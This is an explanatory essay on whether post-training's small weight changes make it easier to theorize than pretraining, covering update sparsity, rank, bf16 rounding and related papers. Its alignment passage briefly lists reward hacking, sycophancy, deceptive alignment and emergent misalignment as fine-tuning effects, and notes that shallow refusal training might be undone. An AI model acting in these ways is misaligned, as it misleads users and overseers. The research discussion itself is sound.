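# Do small parameter changes make post-training easier to theorize than pretraining?

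## What is the argument from small changes?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities are its weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they start with random values and adjust them over trillions of tokens of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions, declines some requests and works through math problems.

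Post-training often changes the weights only a little. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, compares three fine-tuned variants of Llama-3.1-8B with the original, weight by weight, and reports small differences centred on zero. The same comparison between Llama and models from the separately pretrained Mistral-7B family gave much larger differences. The argument from small changes is that post-training should be easier to theorize than pretraining, because explaining a small adjustment seems easier than explaining how the whole model came to be. But "small" and "easier to theorize" are both loose terms, and the argument can fail because of either.

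### The stages of post-training

The usual order, as Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, is pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with responses they approve of, and train the model to imitate the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining. What differs is the text, the starting weights and the length of the training, so if SFT is easier to theorize, the reason has to lie in one of those. (Many papers say "fine-tuning" for any stage of post-training, though they most often mean this one.)

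In preference optimization, people or another model mark which of two responses is better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with a fixed collection of pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as a kind of reinforcement learning, so their reinforcement learning figures include DPO.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers math or programming problems, an automatic check scores the answers, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The model generates its own training text, and that text changes as its weights change, so predicting the outcome of training also requires predicting that text.

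### Four measures of an update

The parameter update from a stage of training is Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the weights before the stage and θ₁ is the weights after it. There are at least four ways to measure its size.

The relative norm is ‖Δθ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0.01 means that the update, as a single vector, is 1% as long as the starting weights.

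Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues write it as 1 − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖₀ / n, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after training, ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries, and n is the number of weights. The value depends on the threshold for counting a weight as unchanged, which they set at a difference of no more than 0.00001. A sparse update does not make a sparse model, because most of the unchanged weights are not zero.

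The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A rank-1 update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so its output depends on only one direction in its input. A rank-r update is a sum of r such products and cannot be written with fewer.

The fourth measure ignores the weights and looks at outputs. If π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities that the model assigns to responses before and after training, the KL divergence between them on a prompt x is

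D(π₁ ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ],

where E is the average over responses y sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Sparsity and rank can disagree completely. Suppose training adds the same nonzero number to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and changes nothing else. This leaves 99.9% of the entries untouched, but the update has rank 1,000, the highest possible, because each diagonal entry acts on a different coordinate of the input. If training instead adds a nonzero constant c to every entry, the sparsity is zero because every entry changes, but the rank is 1 because the update is a column of ones times a row of ones, scaled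 by c.

The two updates can have the same norm and still have different effects. The diagonal update has norm d√1,000, about 31.6d, and the constant update has norm 1,000c, so the norms are equal if d is 31.6 times c. The diagonal update adds d times the input to the output. The constant update adds c times the sum of the input's entries to every coordinate of the output, so it has no effect on an input whose entries sum to zero. For an input of all ones, it adds 1,000c to each coordinate, about 32 times as much as the diagonal update does. If this matrix fed a model's output probabilities, the KL divergence would depend heavily on the inputs used to measure it.

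Both patterns have counterparts in practice. The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined left at least two thirds of the weights unchanged, and those whose rank they measured were nearly full-rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. That product has low rank by construction but can change every entry of the weight matrix. The claim that post-training makes small changes is therefore incomplete without a measure of size.

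### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Post-training changes the weights only slightly.
2. When the weights change that slightly, the outputs respond almost linearly: twice the update gives twice the change in output, and the effects of separate updates add up.
3. People can compute this linear description, or at least understand it.
4. The description covers the behaviour that matters.

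If all four premises hold, a theory of post-training can leave out most of what makes neural networks hard to analyse. But no premise follows from the one before it. The first compares the update with the starting weights, while the second depends on how quickly the model's derivatives change as the weights move, so an update that is tiny relative to the weights may still change the derivatives a lot. The third is also more demanding than it sounds, because in a model with 7 billion weights, the linear description of a single output on a single input already consists of 7 billion derivatives, all of which depend on the weights that pretraining produced.

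Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) probably come closest to making the full argument, in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They add an explicit penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and use the approximation to predict how well low-rank adapters will perform before training them. They criticize earlier work on linear approximations for assuming that the weights stay close to their pretrained values. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning is not always linear when nothing constrains it. Their proofs assume a squared-error loss, which is not the loss ordinarily used to train language models. In a survey of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that recent evidence suggests language model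 fine-tuning is nearly linear, but they give the claim only one sentence and base it on two earlier papers.

A second version of the argument comes from interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, and does not rely on the premise about linearity. It concerns "model diffing", the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. The LessWrong page *Model diffing* traces the phrase to a post on the views of the researcher Chris Olah, and explains the hope that safety reviewers might review models as programmers review software, by reading what has changed since the last version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reasons that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so its modifications should be limited in scope, and studying them could be "more tractable" than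 studying the full model. A blog post on the same work, *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why*, makes the claim slightly more firmly ("should be more tractable") and adds that the changes are more targeted.

The amount of computation is a rough measure of the size of a change, since a short run with large steps can change the weights a lot. Minder and colleagues' own experiments also show that even a limited difference can be hard to study. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of internal concepts for both models. The crosscoder's training objective made many concepts seem to exist only in the chat model when they were also present in the base model. A corrected version still found some concepts specific to the chat model, including several related to refusing requests and one for false information.

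The same authors write that earlier studies have supposed fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but that conclusive evidence for this is still lacking. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the idea more support, reporting that recent work suggests fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to existing representations and circuitry. It warns that if training a model to refuse harmful requests is a shallow edit, someone may be able to undo it easily.

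### Why pretraining looks like the harder case

Pretraining has to build the model's features, the internal quantities that respond to things like the topic of a passage or the grammar of a sentence, because random weights contain no useful ones. In the linear approximation, as Simon and colleagues explain, hidden representations barely change during training, so the approximation leaves out how a network acquires its features, and it often overstates how much data learning requires. Post-training starts with features already in place. If it mostly adjusts how the model uses them, a linear account could work.

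On this view, pretraining and post-training differ in degree. The post *Learning to interpret weight differences in language models* observes that pretraining is also a weight difference, between a random network and a trained one. Explaining such a large difference means explaining the whole model.

The claim that a good starting point helps has some formal support. In *Low-rank fine-tuning lies between lazy training and feature learning*, Dayi and Chen prove that, in a simplified setting, a network that starts from the base model reaches its target in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, while learning the same target from scratch can take significantly more. Their result does not rely on lazy training, the regime in which a model behaves as if it were linear in its weights. As their title indicates, low-rank fine-tuning falls outside that regime. Post-training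 could therefore be easier to theorize than pretraining even if the second premise is false.

Starting from pretrained weights also makes theory harder, because much of the existing theory relies on the known statistics of random weights, and pretrained weights have no such known statistics. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason why current theory can seem too primitive for fine-tuning, and they address it by assuming that the new task is closely related to what the model learned in pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that in simple networks, the weights left by pretraining shift fine-tuning between lazy training and feature learning. If large models behave the same way, choosing the right mathematics for post-training requires knowing something about pretraining.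 *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, again for small networks, that fine-tuning can add a feature that pretraining never supplied.

### What "predictable" could mean

Doing a training run shows what it does, so a useful prediction has to come earlier or take less compute. The prediction can have at least three targets.

A prediction about post-training can concern the final weights θ₁, given the starting weights θ₀, the data and the algorithm. It can also concern benchmark scores, which measure the model's average performance on a fixed set of questions. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attempt something like this when they forecast how well an adapter will do on its task. A third kind of prediction concerns how the model will behave on inputs that appeared in neither the training data nor the tests.

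Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who knew every final weight would still have to run the model on an input to learn its response, and could not run it on all possible inputs. We can infer even less from a test score. In the matrix example, if the entries of each test input summed to zero, the constant update would leave the score unchanged, however large the constant.

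The fourth premise is weakest for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend and care most about behaviour in new situations. Developers can measure a benchmark score once training is over, so forecasting it saves money and time, but they can't measure in advance how a model will behave in situations that arise only after release. The model diffing post lists reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and deceptive alignment (seeming to share the developers' aims while pursuing others) as behaviours that emerge during fine-tuning. A footnote adds that base models can probably show them too, but that fine-tuning is likely to change how often they occur and what triggers them. Such failures may also be rare, and averages hide rare events. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will one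 day give safety work rigorous foundations, but they describe it as a theory of coarse aggregate statistics and average cases. They also expect it to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and whether a response is deceptive is a question of meaning.

The most direct rejection of the argument also concerns behaviour outside the training examples. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove, for a squared-error loss and a small number of training examples, that small movement in the weights cannot by itself prevent a few edits from changing a model's unrelated behaviour. This counters the intuition that a large model should absorb such edits without spillover, above all when the weights barely move. They also cite two earlier findings against that intuition. Training a model to use archaic bird names can give it a broader nineteenth-century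 persona, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model behave badly in general, which is known as emergent misalignment. Their own experiments use linear and simple non-linear models, so the step to language models remains a conjecture.

Their proof holds in the lazy regime, where the first two premises are true. It therefore counts against the belief that a small change stays contained. It counts less against the belief that a small change is open to theory, because the bound on spillover is itself a theoretical result that the linear description makes possible. But to calculate the bound, we must first specify the population of inputs on which to measure spillover, which is the hard part when predicting behaviour in new situations.

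## How much of a model's weights does post-training change?

Researchers can test the first premise, that post-training changes the weights only slightly, by direct measurement, because developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after a stage of training. The best-known comparison seemed to show that reinforcement learning (RL) leaves most of a model's weights exactly the same. Later measurements found a smaller share of unchanged weights, and researchers attributed much of it to the way computers round numbers.

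### The sparse-update finding

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after RL. The pairs covered seven training methods, including some that train on answers the model has just generated, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some that don't have to, such as DPO. In all ten pairs, most weights had the same value after training as before. The unchanged share ranged from 68.5%, for a 7-billion-weight math model trained with GRPO, to 96.0%, for a model trained with KTO, a preference method that uses single responses marked good or bad. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a pretrained model for about 8,000 steps, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged.

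SFT looked very different. In the models they checked, it left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged.

(The range for RL is a little tidier than the data. An appendix lists a Mistral model, trained with the preference method ORPO, in which only 53.2% of the weights stayed the same by the same test.)

Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights. The exception was layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals passing between layers, whose weights hardly changed. The rank of the updates, averaged over each model's matrices, was 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models measured.

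Rank is a weak test of an update's complexity, though. It counts every direction the update moves along, however small the movement, and scattered changes to individual entries nearly always produce a high rank. Rounding each of the resulting weights separately would usually bring even an exactly rank-1 update close to full rank. A high-rank update can still have most of its size along a few directions, and whether it does is relevant to whether a run can be forecast from its first steps.

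Mukherjee and colleagues also examined 21 intermediate checkpoints of one model trained with an RL method called PRIME. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their old values, and 20% ended up different. They took this as a sign that training updates a small "subnetwork" and leaves most weights untouched. If RL acted on a fifth of the weights and the pretrained model determined which fifth, theory would be easier because a theorist could treat the other weights as constants.

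### On-policy data as an explanation

The KL penalty does not seem to explain why RL leaves so many weights unchanged. Developers often add this term to the training objective to stop the model's outputs from moving too far from where they started. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a preference method that has no such term, also gave sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues also judge that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, has little effect.

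Their preferred explanation is that the training data is on-policy, meaning the model wrote it, or at least close to what the model would write. They reason that if a model already gives a text high probability, learning from it requires little change to the weights. SFT normally uses text from elsewhere, which would explain its dense updates.

To test this, they looked for cases where SFT used the model's own outputs or preference optimization used data from elsewhere. In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on those. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in a Qwen math model, and an iterated version left 69.4% unchanged. DPO, a preference optimization method, left only about 7% unchanged when its data was far from the model's own outputs, compared with 81.4% for a DPO model that had first gone through SFT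 on similar data.

This is decent evidence that knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL isn't enough to tell how many of its weights changed. It is weaker evidence that on-policy data is the cause, because several of the comparisons use public checkpoints from different developers, which differ in more than their data. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is probably the most important of these differences because of how computers store weights.

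### How rounding hides small steps

Most language models store and use their weights in bf16, a format that gives each number 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next. So for a weight w with 2ᵉ ≤ |w| < 2ᵉ⁺¹, the gap between neighbouring bf16 values is

gap = 2ᵉ⁻⁷.

The gap between adjacent storable values doubles whenever a weight's magnitude passes a power of two, so a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes.

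A weight of about 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (0.0313), where adjacent bf16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. When training begins from a bf16 checkpoint, the weight starts exactly on a bf16 value and has to move half that gap, about 0.00006, to round to a different one. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, and Adam, the optimizer used in nearly all language model training, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. The weight therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. If the steps go up and down at random, it needs about 400, because the distance covered by a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

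The same calculation for other sizes of weight gives very different results:

| Size of the weight | Gap between bf16 values | Steps of 0.000003, all in one direction, to cross half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | about 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | about 80 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | about 1,300 |

The last row suggests that layer normalization weights hardly change simply because developers usually start them at 1, where the gaps between representable numbers are very wide.

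Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each training step, because they wanted to send updated weights between distant computers without sending the whole model each time. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on math problems with GRPO, for 400 steps each, and compared the bf16 weights before and after every step. On average, about 99% of the weights did not change in a given step.

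However, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. The sparsity appears afterwards, when the computer rounds the updated weights, so a weight may receive a non-zero gradient at every step and still keep the same stored value. This undercuts the idea that a small subnetwork does the learning while the rest of the model receives no training signal.

Miahi and Belilovsky can also explain the size of the effect. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's magnitude to change its stored value, so at a learning rate of 0.000003 the threshold is a magnitude of about 0.0008. In the five models, 94.8 to 97.6% of the weights are larger than that and should therefore keep their stored values after a single step. Miahi and Belilovsky observed a slightly higher share, and suggest this is because some weights receive pushes in alternating directions and many sit near the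 middle of a rounding interval.

These small steps can survive rounding. The training program usually keeps a more precise, 32-bit copy of the weights, applies each step to that copy, and rounds it to bf16 whenever it runs the model. Small steps can add up in the 32-bit copy until the rounded value changes. If a developer trains in bf16 alone, the small steps are lost.

Rounding therefore explains the sparsity of a single step better than the sparsity of a whole run. Over 400 steps in one direction, the weight of 0.02 would move 0.0012, about ten times the gap between neighboring bf16 values, so its stored value would clearly change. If the stored value is the same at the end of the run, most of the steps must have cancelled out. An unchanged weight in a finished model is one whose net movement was too small to register, which in bf16 means less than about 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight's size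 if it started exactly on a stored value.

Post-training changes only a sparse set of weights in the released bf16 model. Changes that never cross a rounding boundary don't appear in those weights, so they have no effect on the model's outputs. But a theory of the training process has to track the higher-precision weights, and nearly all of those change.

### Measuring again

The test that produced the original figures did not take the format into account. Mukherjee and colleagues had used the same tolerance of 0.00001 for weights of every size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that this treats small weights badly. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 passes as unchanged, although the two numbers are more than a hundred bf16 values apart. They replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one and counted a weight as unchanged if

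|w₁ − w₀| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w₀|, |w₁|).

Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.1%, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is identical.

With this test, RL left between 36 and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6 and 18.8%. RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but its figures are lower and vary far more than before. Some of the spread comes from the choice of models, since most in this set are newer. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining trained models, makes it possible to separate the effect of the models from that of the test, because it applies the fixed tolerance to two of the models that Zhu and colleagues had measured. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeat their measurements in an appendix with a far stricter tolerance of 0.00000001.

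| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
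| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% | Wu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% | Wu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |

The sparsity figure for the model that looked sparsest falls 24 points from 96.0%, while the figure for the one that looked densest barely changes, so the fixed tolerance does not rank the models reliably. RL also does not always leave more weights unchanged than SFT. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found 60.4% of weights unchanged in an SFT model and 46.5% in an RL model.

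If the sparsity appears because of rounding, larger steps should make it go away. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in an RL run, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Their paper and one by Miahi and Belilovsky both cite a related experiment by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, in which training with 32-bit weights removed nearly all of it. Performance did not improve as a result, so the sparsity does not seem to hurt performance or to be necessary for RL.

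Differences in learning rate, rather than on-policy data, may explain why RL changes fewer stored weights than SFT. RL usually runs at lower learning rates because large steps make it unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO broke down at learning rates above about 0.000005. If an SFT run uses larger steps than an RL run, it will change more of the stored weights even if the source of the data has no effect. Miahi and Belilovsky also let training continue for up to 32 steps before generating new answers, and more than 98.5% of stored weights still stayed the same at each step. This doesn't refute the on-policy explanation, since the stale answers came from a recent version of the same model, but it shows that per-step sparsity does not depend on perfectly fresh data. Comparing SFT and RL at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps, on data equally close to the model's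 own would separate the two explanations.

Zhu and colleagues do not think rounding is the full explanation either. They argue that it amplifies a pattern that must already exist, because the 32-bit copy of the weights would otherwise accumulate the small steps until they showed. On their account, each RL step can change the model's outputs only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the step towards some weights and away from others, and rounding hides changes that are too small to register. They are right that rounding alone is not enough, since something has to make the small steps cancel, but ordinary noise in the gradients would also do this. Evidence for the role of the pretrained structure would therefore have to come from where the changes fall.

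### Retraining the subnetwork alone

An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues seems to confirm that the subnetwork matters. They identified which weights had changed in a finished RL run, then retrained the starting model on the same data, updating only those weights. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

The retrained models did as well as the originals or slightly better. The average score on five reasoning tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO, and the score on a set of competition math problems rose from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME. This is evidence that the model can reach the same accuracy without changing the frozen weights. The result is less useful for prediction, because the subnetwork could be identified only after the run was complete.

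They also make the stronger claim that retraining recovers nearly the same model, weight for weight. With the usual tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights agreed for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights agreed for both.

Both figures need a baseline, because the frozen weights agree automatically: neither run changed them. If the DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as the public DPO model with the same kind of starting point did, then only 18.6% could differ between the two runs. The 6.0% that did differ make up almost a third of those.

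The perfect agreement within 0.0001 is even less informative. The learning rate in these runs peaked at 0.0000005. At that rate, a weight needs 200 typical steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, and most weights probably moved by much less over the whole run. Two models that had learned quite different things could therefore agree within 0.0001 on nearly every weight. The starting model, which had not been through RL, might also agree with them that closely. Comparing it with a trained model at the same tolerance would test this, but Mukherjee and colleagues report agreement at looser tolerances only for the two trained models.

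Stored bf16 values are further apart for larger weights, so the changes that a tolerance of 0.0001 can detect depend on the size of the weight. For weights above 0.0156, neighbouring values are more than 0.0001 apart, so the test detects any change in the stored value. But rounding is also most likely to keep these large weights from changing. For smaller weights, which make up about half or more of the weights in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, the test misses changes of at least one step between stored values.

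### Shared positions and unshared directions

Different runs also change more of the same weights than chance would predict, which is the other evidence for a special subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, so if the two sets were independent, about 36.7% of the weights changed in the first run would also have changed in the second. The actual figure was 60.5%. They also compared two runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights changed in one run, 59.1% also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. In the other direction, the overlap was 33.2%, compared with 12.9% by chance.

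Zhu and colleagues found something similar in five RL models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both models by the number changed in at least one. In a block near the middle of the network, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The overlap is clearly above chance but some way below 1, the ratio if every run changed the same weights.

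The chance baselines are also too easy to beat, because they assume that every weight is equally likely to change. At a typical RL learning rate, a weight of 0.001 needs one or two steps to register a change, while a weight of 0.1 needs about 80. Two runs with unrelated gradients would therefore still change many of the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues confirm that the changes fall on small weights more often than chance would predict. A fairer baseline would draw at random from weights of similar size, but neither paper reports one.

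Weight size does not seem to fully explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues mapped the changed weights and saw stripes, with some rows or columns of a matrix changing in most runs and others in few. The stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Rounding could produce them only if entire rows or columns had unusually small weights or received unusually consistent gradients. If the gradients were the cause, the stripes would reflect something real about how the model learns.

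In their most striking experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the weights in selected layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function the network computes, then ran RL. In the attention part of a network, which moves information between positions in a text, the signal passes through a "value" matrix and later through an "output" matrix. Multiplying the value matrix by a rotation and the output matrix by the matching inverse rotation changes nearly all of their entries, but the rotations cancel, so the network computes exactly the same function. In one layer, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units within a layer. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the level of chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others.

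They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates, but it is hard to conclude that much from it.

 

A rotated matrix has the same singular values (the sizes of its independent directions) as the original and computes the same function together with its partner. What differs is how the individual entries are written down. Under plain gradient descent, the update would simply rotate along with the matrix:

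ΔW′ = ΔW R.

If the weights were rotated, the model would learn exactly the same thing, but the changes would land on different entries. In practice the match is not exact, because Adam scales each entry separately, but the conclusion still holds. The experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on the coordinates in which pretraining happened to leave the weights. It does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding, because rotation also changes which entries are small.

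The pretrained model can be used to predict roughly which weights matter less for RL, though the measured differences are only a few points. Zhu and colleagues chose which weights to train by looking only at the pretrained model. They defined "principal" weights as the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. On four sets of math problems, a 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 57.4% after 320 steps of full training. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. Training the smallest weights, about 59% of the total, gave 56.7%. Rounding may contribute to these differences, since principal weights tend to be large and small steps take longer to show in large weights.

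We could know which weights will change and still know little about what the model will learn, because two updates can change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, one run might add (1, 1, 1, 1) to the weights of a four-weight model, and another might add (1, −1, 1, −1). Both runs change all four weights, but the updates are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

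Real RL runs look rather like this. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The two models in each pair had trained on math from the same starting model, and their updates to each layer were almost perpendicular. The smaller pair included DeepScaleR, which started from the same model as those in which Zhu and colleagues found overlapping positions.

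They investigate what this means in practice for model merging, in which developers add the updates from several trained models to a common starting model to try to combine their abilities without more training. They merged two 7-billion-weight RL models with several standard methods and tested the results on grade-school math. Every merged model did worse than the average of the two original models. When they applied the same methods to two SFT models, the merged models did better than the average of the two originals, although those originals were not very accurate.

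Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the perpendicular updates, which they describe as separate shortcuts through the space of possible weights. I doubt that the measurement supports this explanation.

 Two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is what one would expect by default. The layer-by-layer comparison also covers only RL models, which leaves open whether SFT updates are any better aligned. And perpendicular updates need not interfere with each other. If the outputs were linear in the weights, averaging two models would average their outputs, whatever the angle between the updates. (Accuracy could still fall, because halving an update may leave the right answer just short of being the most probable one.)

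The near-zero similarity matters for a theory of post-training even if it does not explain the failed merges. The signs and sizes of the weight changes determine what an update does, and they differ between runs that start from the same weights and train for the same kind of task. A theory that used the pretrained model to predict only which weights change would leave out the signs and sizes.

### The size of the whole update

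Rounding matters much less for the relative norm, which records how far the weights moved altogether.

The numbers in Miahi and Belilovsky allow a rough estimate of the relative norm of the change. If every step has the typical size and goes in the same direction, a weight would move about 0.0012 in 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. The average magnitude of a weight in Qwen2.5-7B is 0.0124, so the relative norm could be at most about 10%. If the steps went in random directions, a weight would typically move 0.00006, and the relative norm would be less than 0.5%. A real run should fall between these two figures, and the high share of unchanged weights suggests that it is nearer the lower one.

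SFT changes the weights more than RL does. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai et al., 2025) reports that updates from SFT and from distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, have norms 10 to 100 times those of RL updates. If "small" means the size of an RL update, a typical SFT update may therefore be too large to qualify, and most post-training pipelines include SFT.

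Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast in the structure of the weight matrices. They compared each matrix's singular values before and after training, and measured how far its leading directions had rotated. RL left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The pattern held for a 14-billion-weight model trained separately with SFT and RL. The two versions reached similar math scores, so the larger weight changes did not produce better results there. The pattern also held for models trained to use tools over many steps, and for two models trained on preferences.

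They conclude that RL and SFT work in different regimes. A difference in size could produce much of the same pattern, however. By a standard theorem that they use themselves, the rotation of a matrix's leading directions is limited by

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update and γ is the gap between the last singular value counted as leading and the next one down. An update a tenth as large has a limit a tenth as high, whatever training method produced it. To show that RL avoids the leading directions, and does not merely take shorter steps, one would have to compare RL and SFT updates of equal norm.

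### Longer runs and more compute

These figures depend on the length of each run, because the changes grow as training continues. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then levelled off at around 80%. Wu and colleagues saw the share fall gradually during PPO training in two smaller models, with 1 and 4 billion weights. Accuracy fluctuated over the same period rather than improving steadily as the update grew.

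The clearest evidence that longer RL training changes more weights comes from the 1.5-billion-weight models measured by Zhu and colleagues. Three models trained on math or code alone left 45.5 to 53.8% of their starting weights unchanged. Two models from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which runs RL for much longer (more than 3,000 steps in the case Zhu and colleagues single out) and on a wider mixture of tasks, left only 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged, the lowest figures for any RL model in the set. Because both the tasks and the length of training differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

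DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems to be a counterexample, with 86.0% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues infer from this that the effect of training length fades as training progresses. But they measured this model with the fixed tolerance, and it is also by far the largest in their set. Within a model family, they found that more of the weights tend to stay unchanged in larger models. They acknowledge that all the models they studied might be undertrained, in which case much more training would reduce the sparsity, but they consider this unlikely.

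How far a long run can move the weights depends on how much its steps cancel out. Quadrupling the length of the run quadruples the distance if the steps keep a steady direction, but only doubles it if they are mostly noise. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which Zhu and colleagues used, 8,000 steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.008. The median weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined has a magnitude of 0.010 to 0.018, so a low learning rate does not guarantee a small update in a run of that length.

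Developers have been putting more compute into RL. Zhu and colleagues, citing the developer xAI, say it now receives substantial resources, especially compared with SFT. The published runs from 2025 differ in length by a factor of more than 20, from PRIME to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the size of the update need not grow with compute. A developer can use extra compute for more steps, longer answers, more answers per problem or a larger model, and only more steps directly lengthen the path the weights can take. With Adam, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. More answers per problem make the gradient less noisy, which could reduce cancellation between steps and move the weights further in the same number of steps. These papers measure change against training steps or between finished checkpoints, so they don't contain a curve of update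 size against compute that could be extended to the runs of 2026.

The measurements also cover only models with public weights. Outside researchers cannot subtract one checkpoint from another for the closed frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and there are no public measurements of how much post-training changes those models' weights. These companies may run RL for longer than the developers of open models do, and may use different learning rates and number formats. Each of these differences would affect both the true size of the change and the share of weights that appear unchanged.

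## When does a small change make training mathematically simple?

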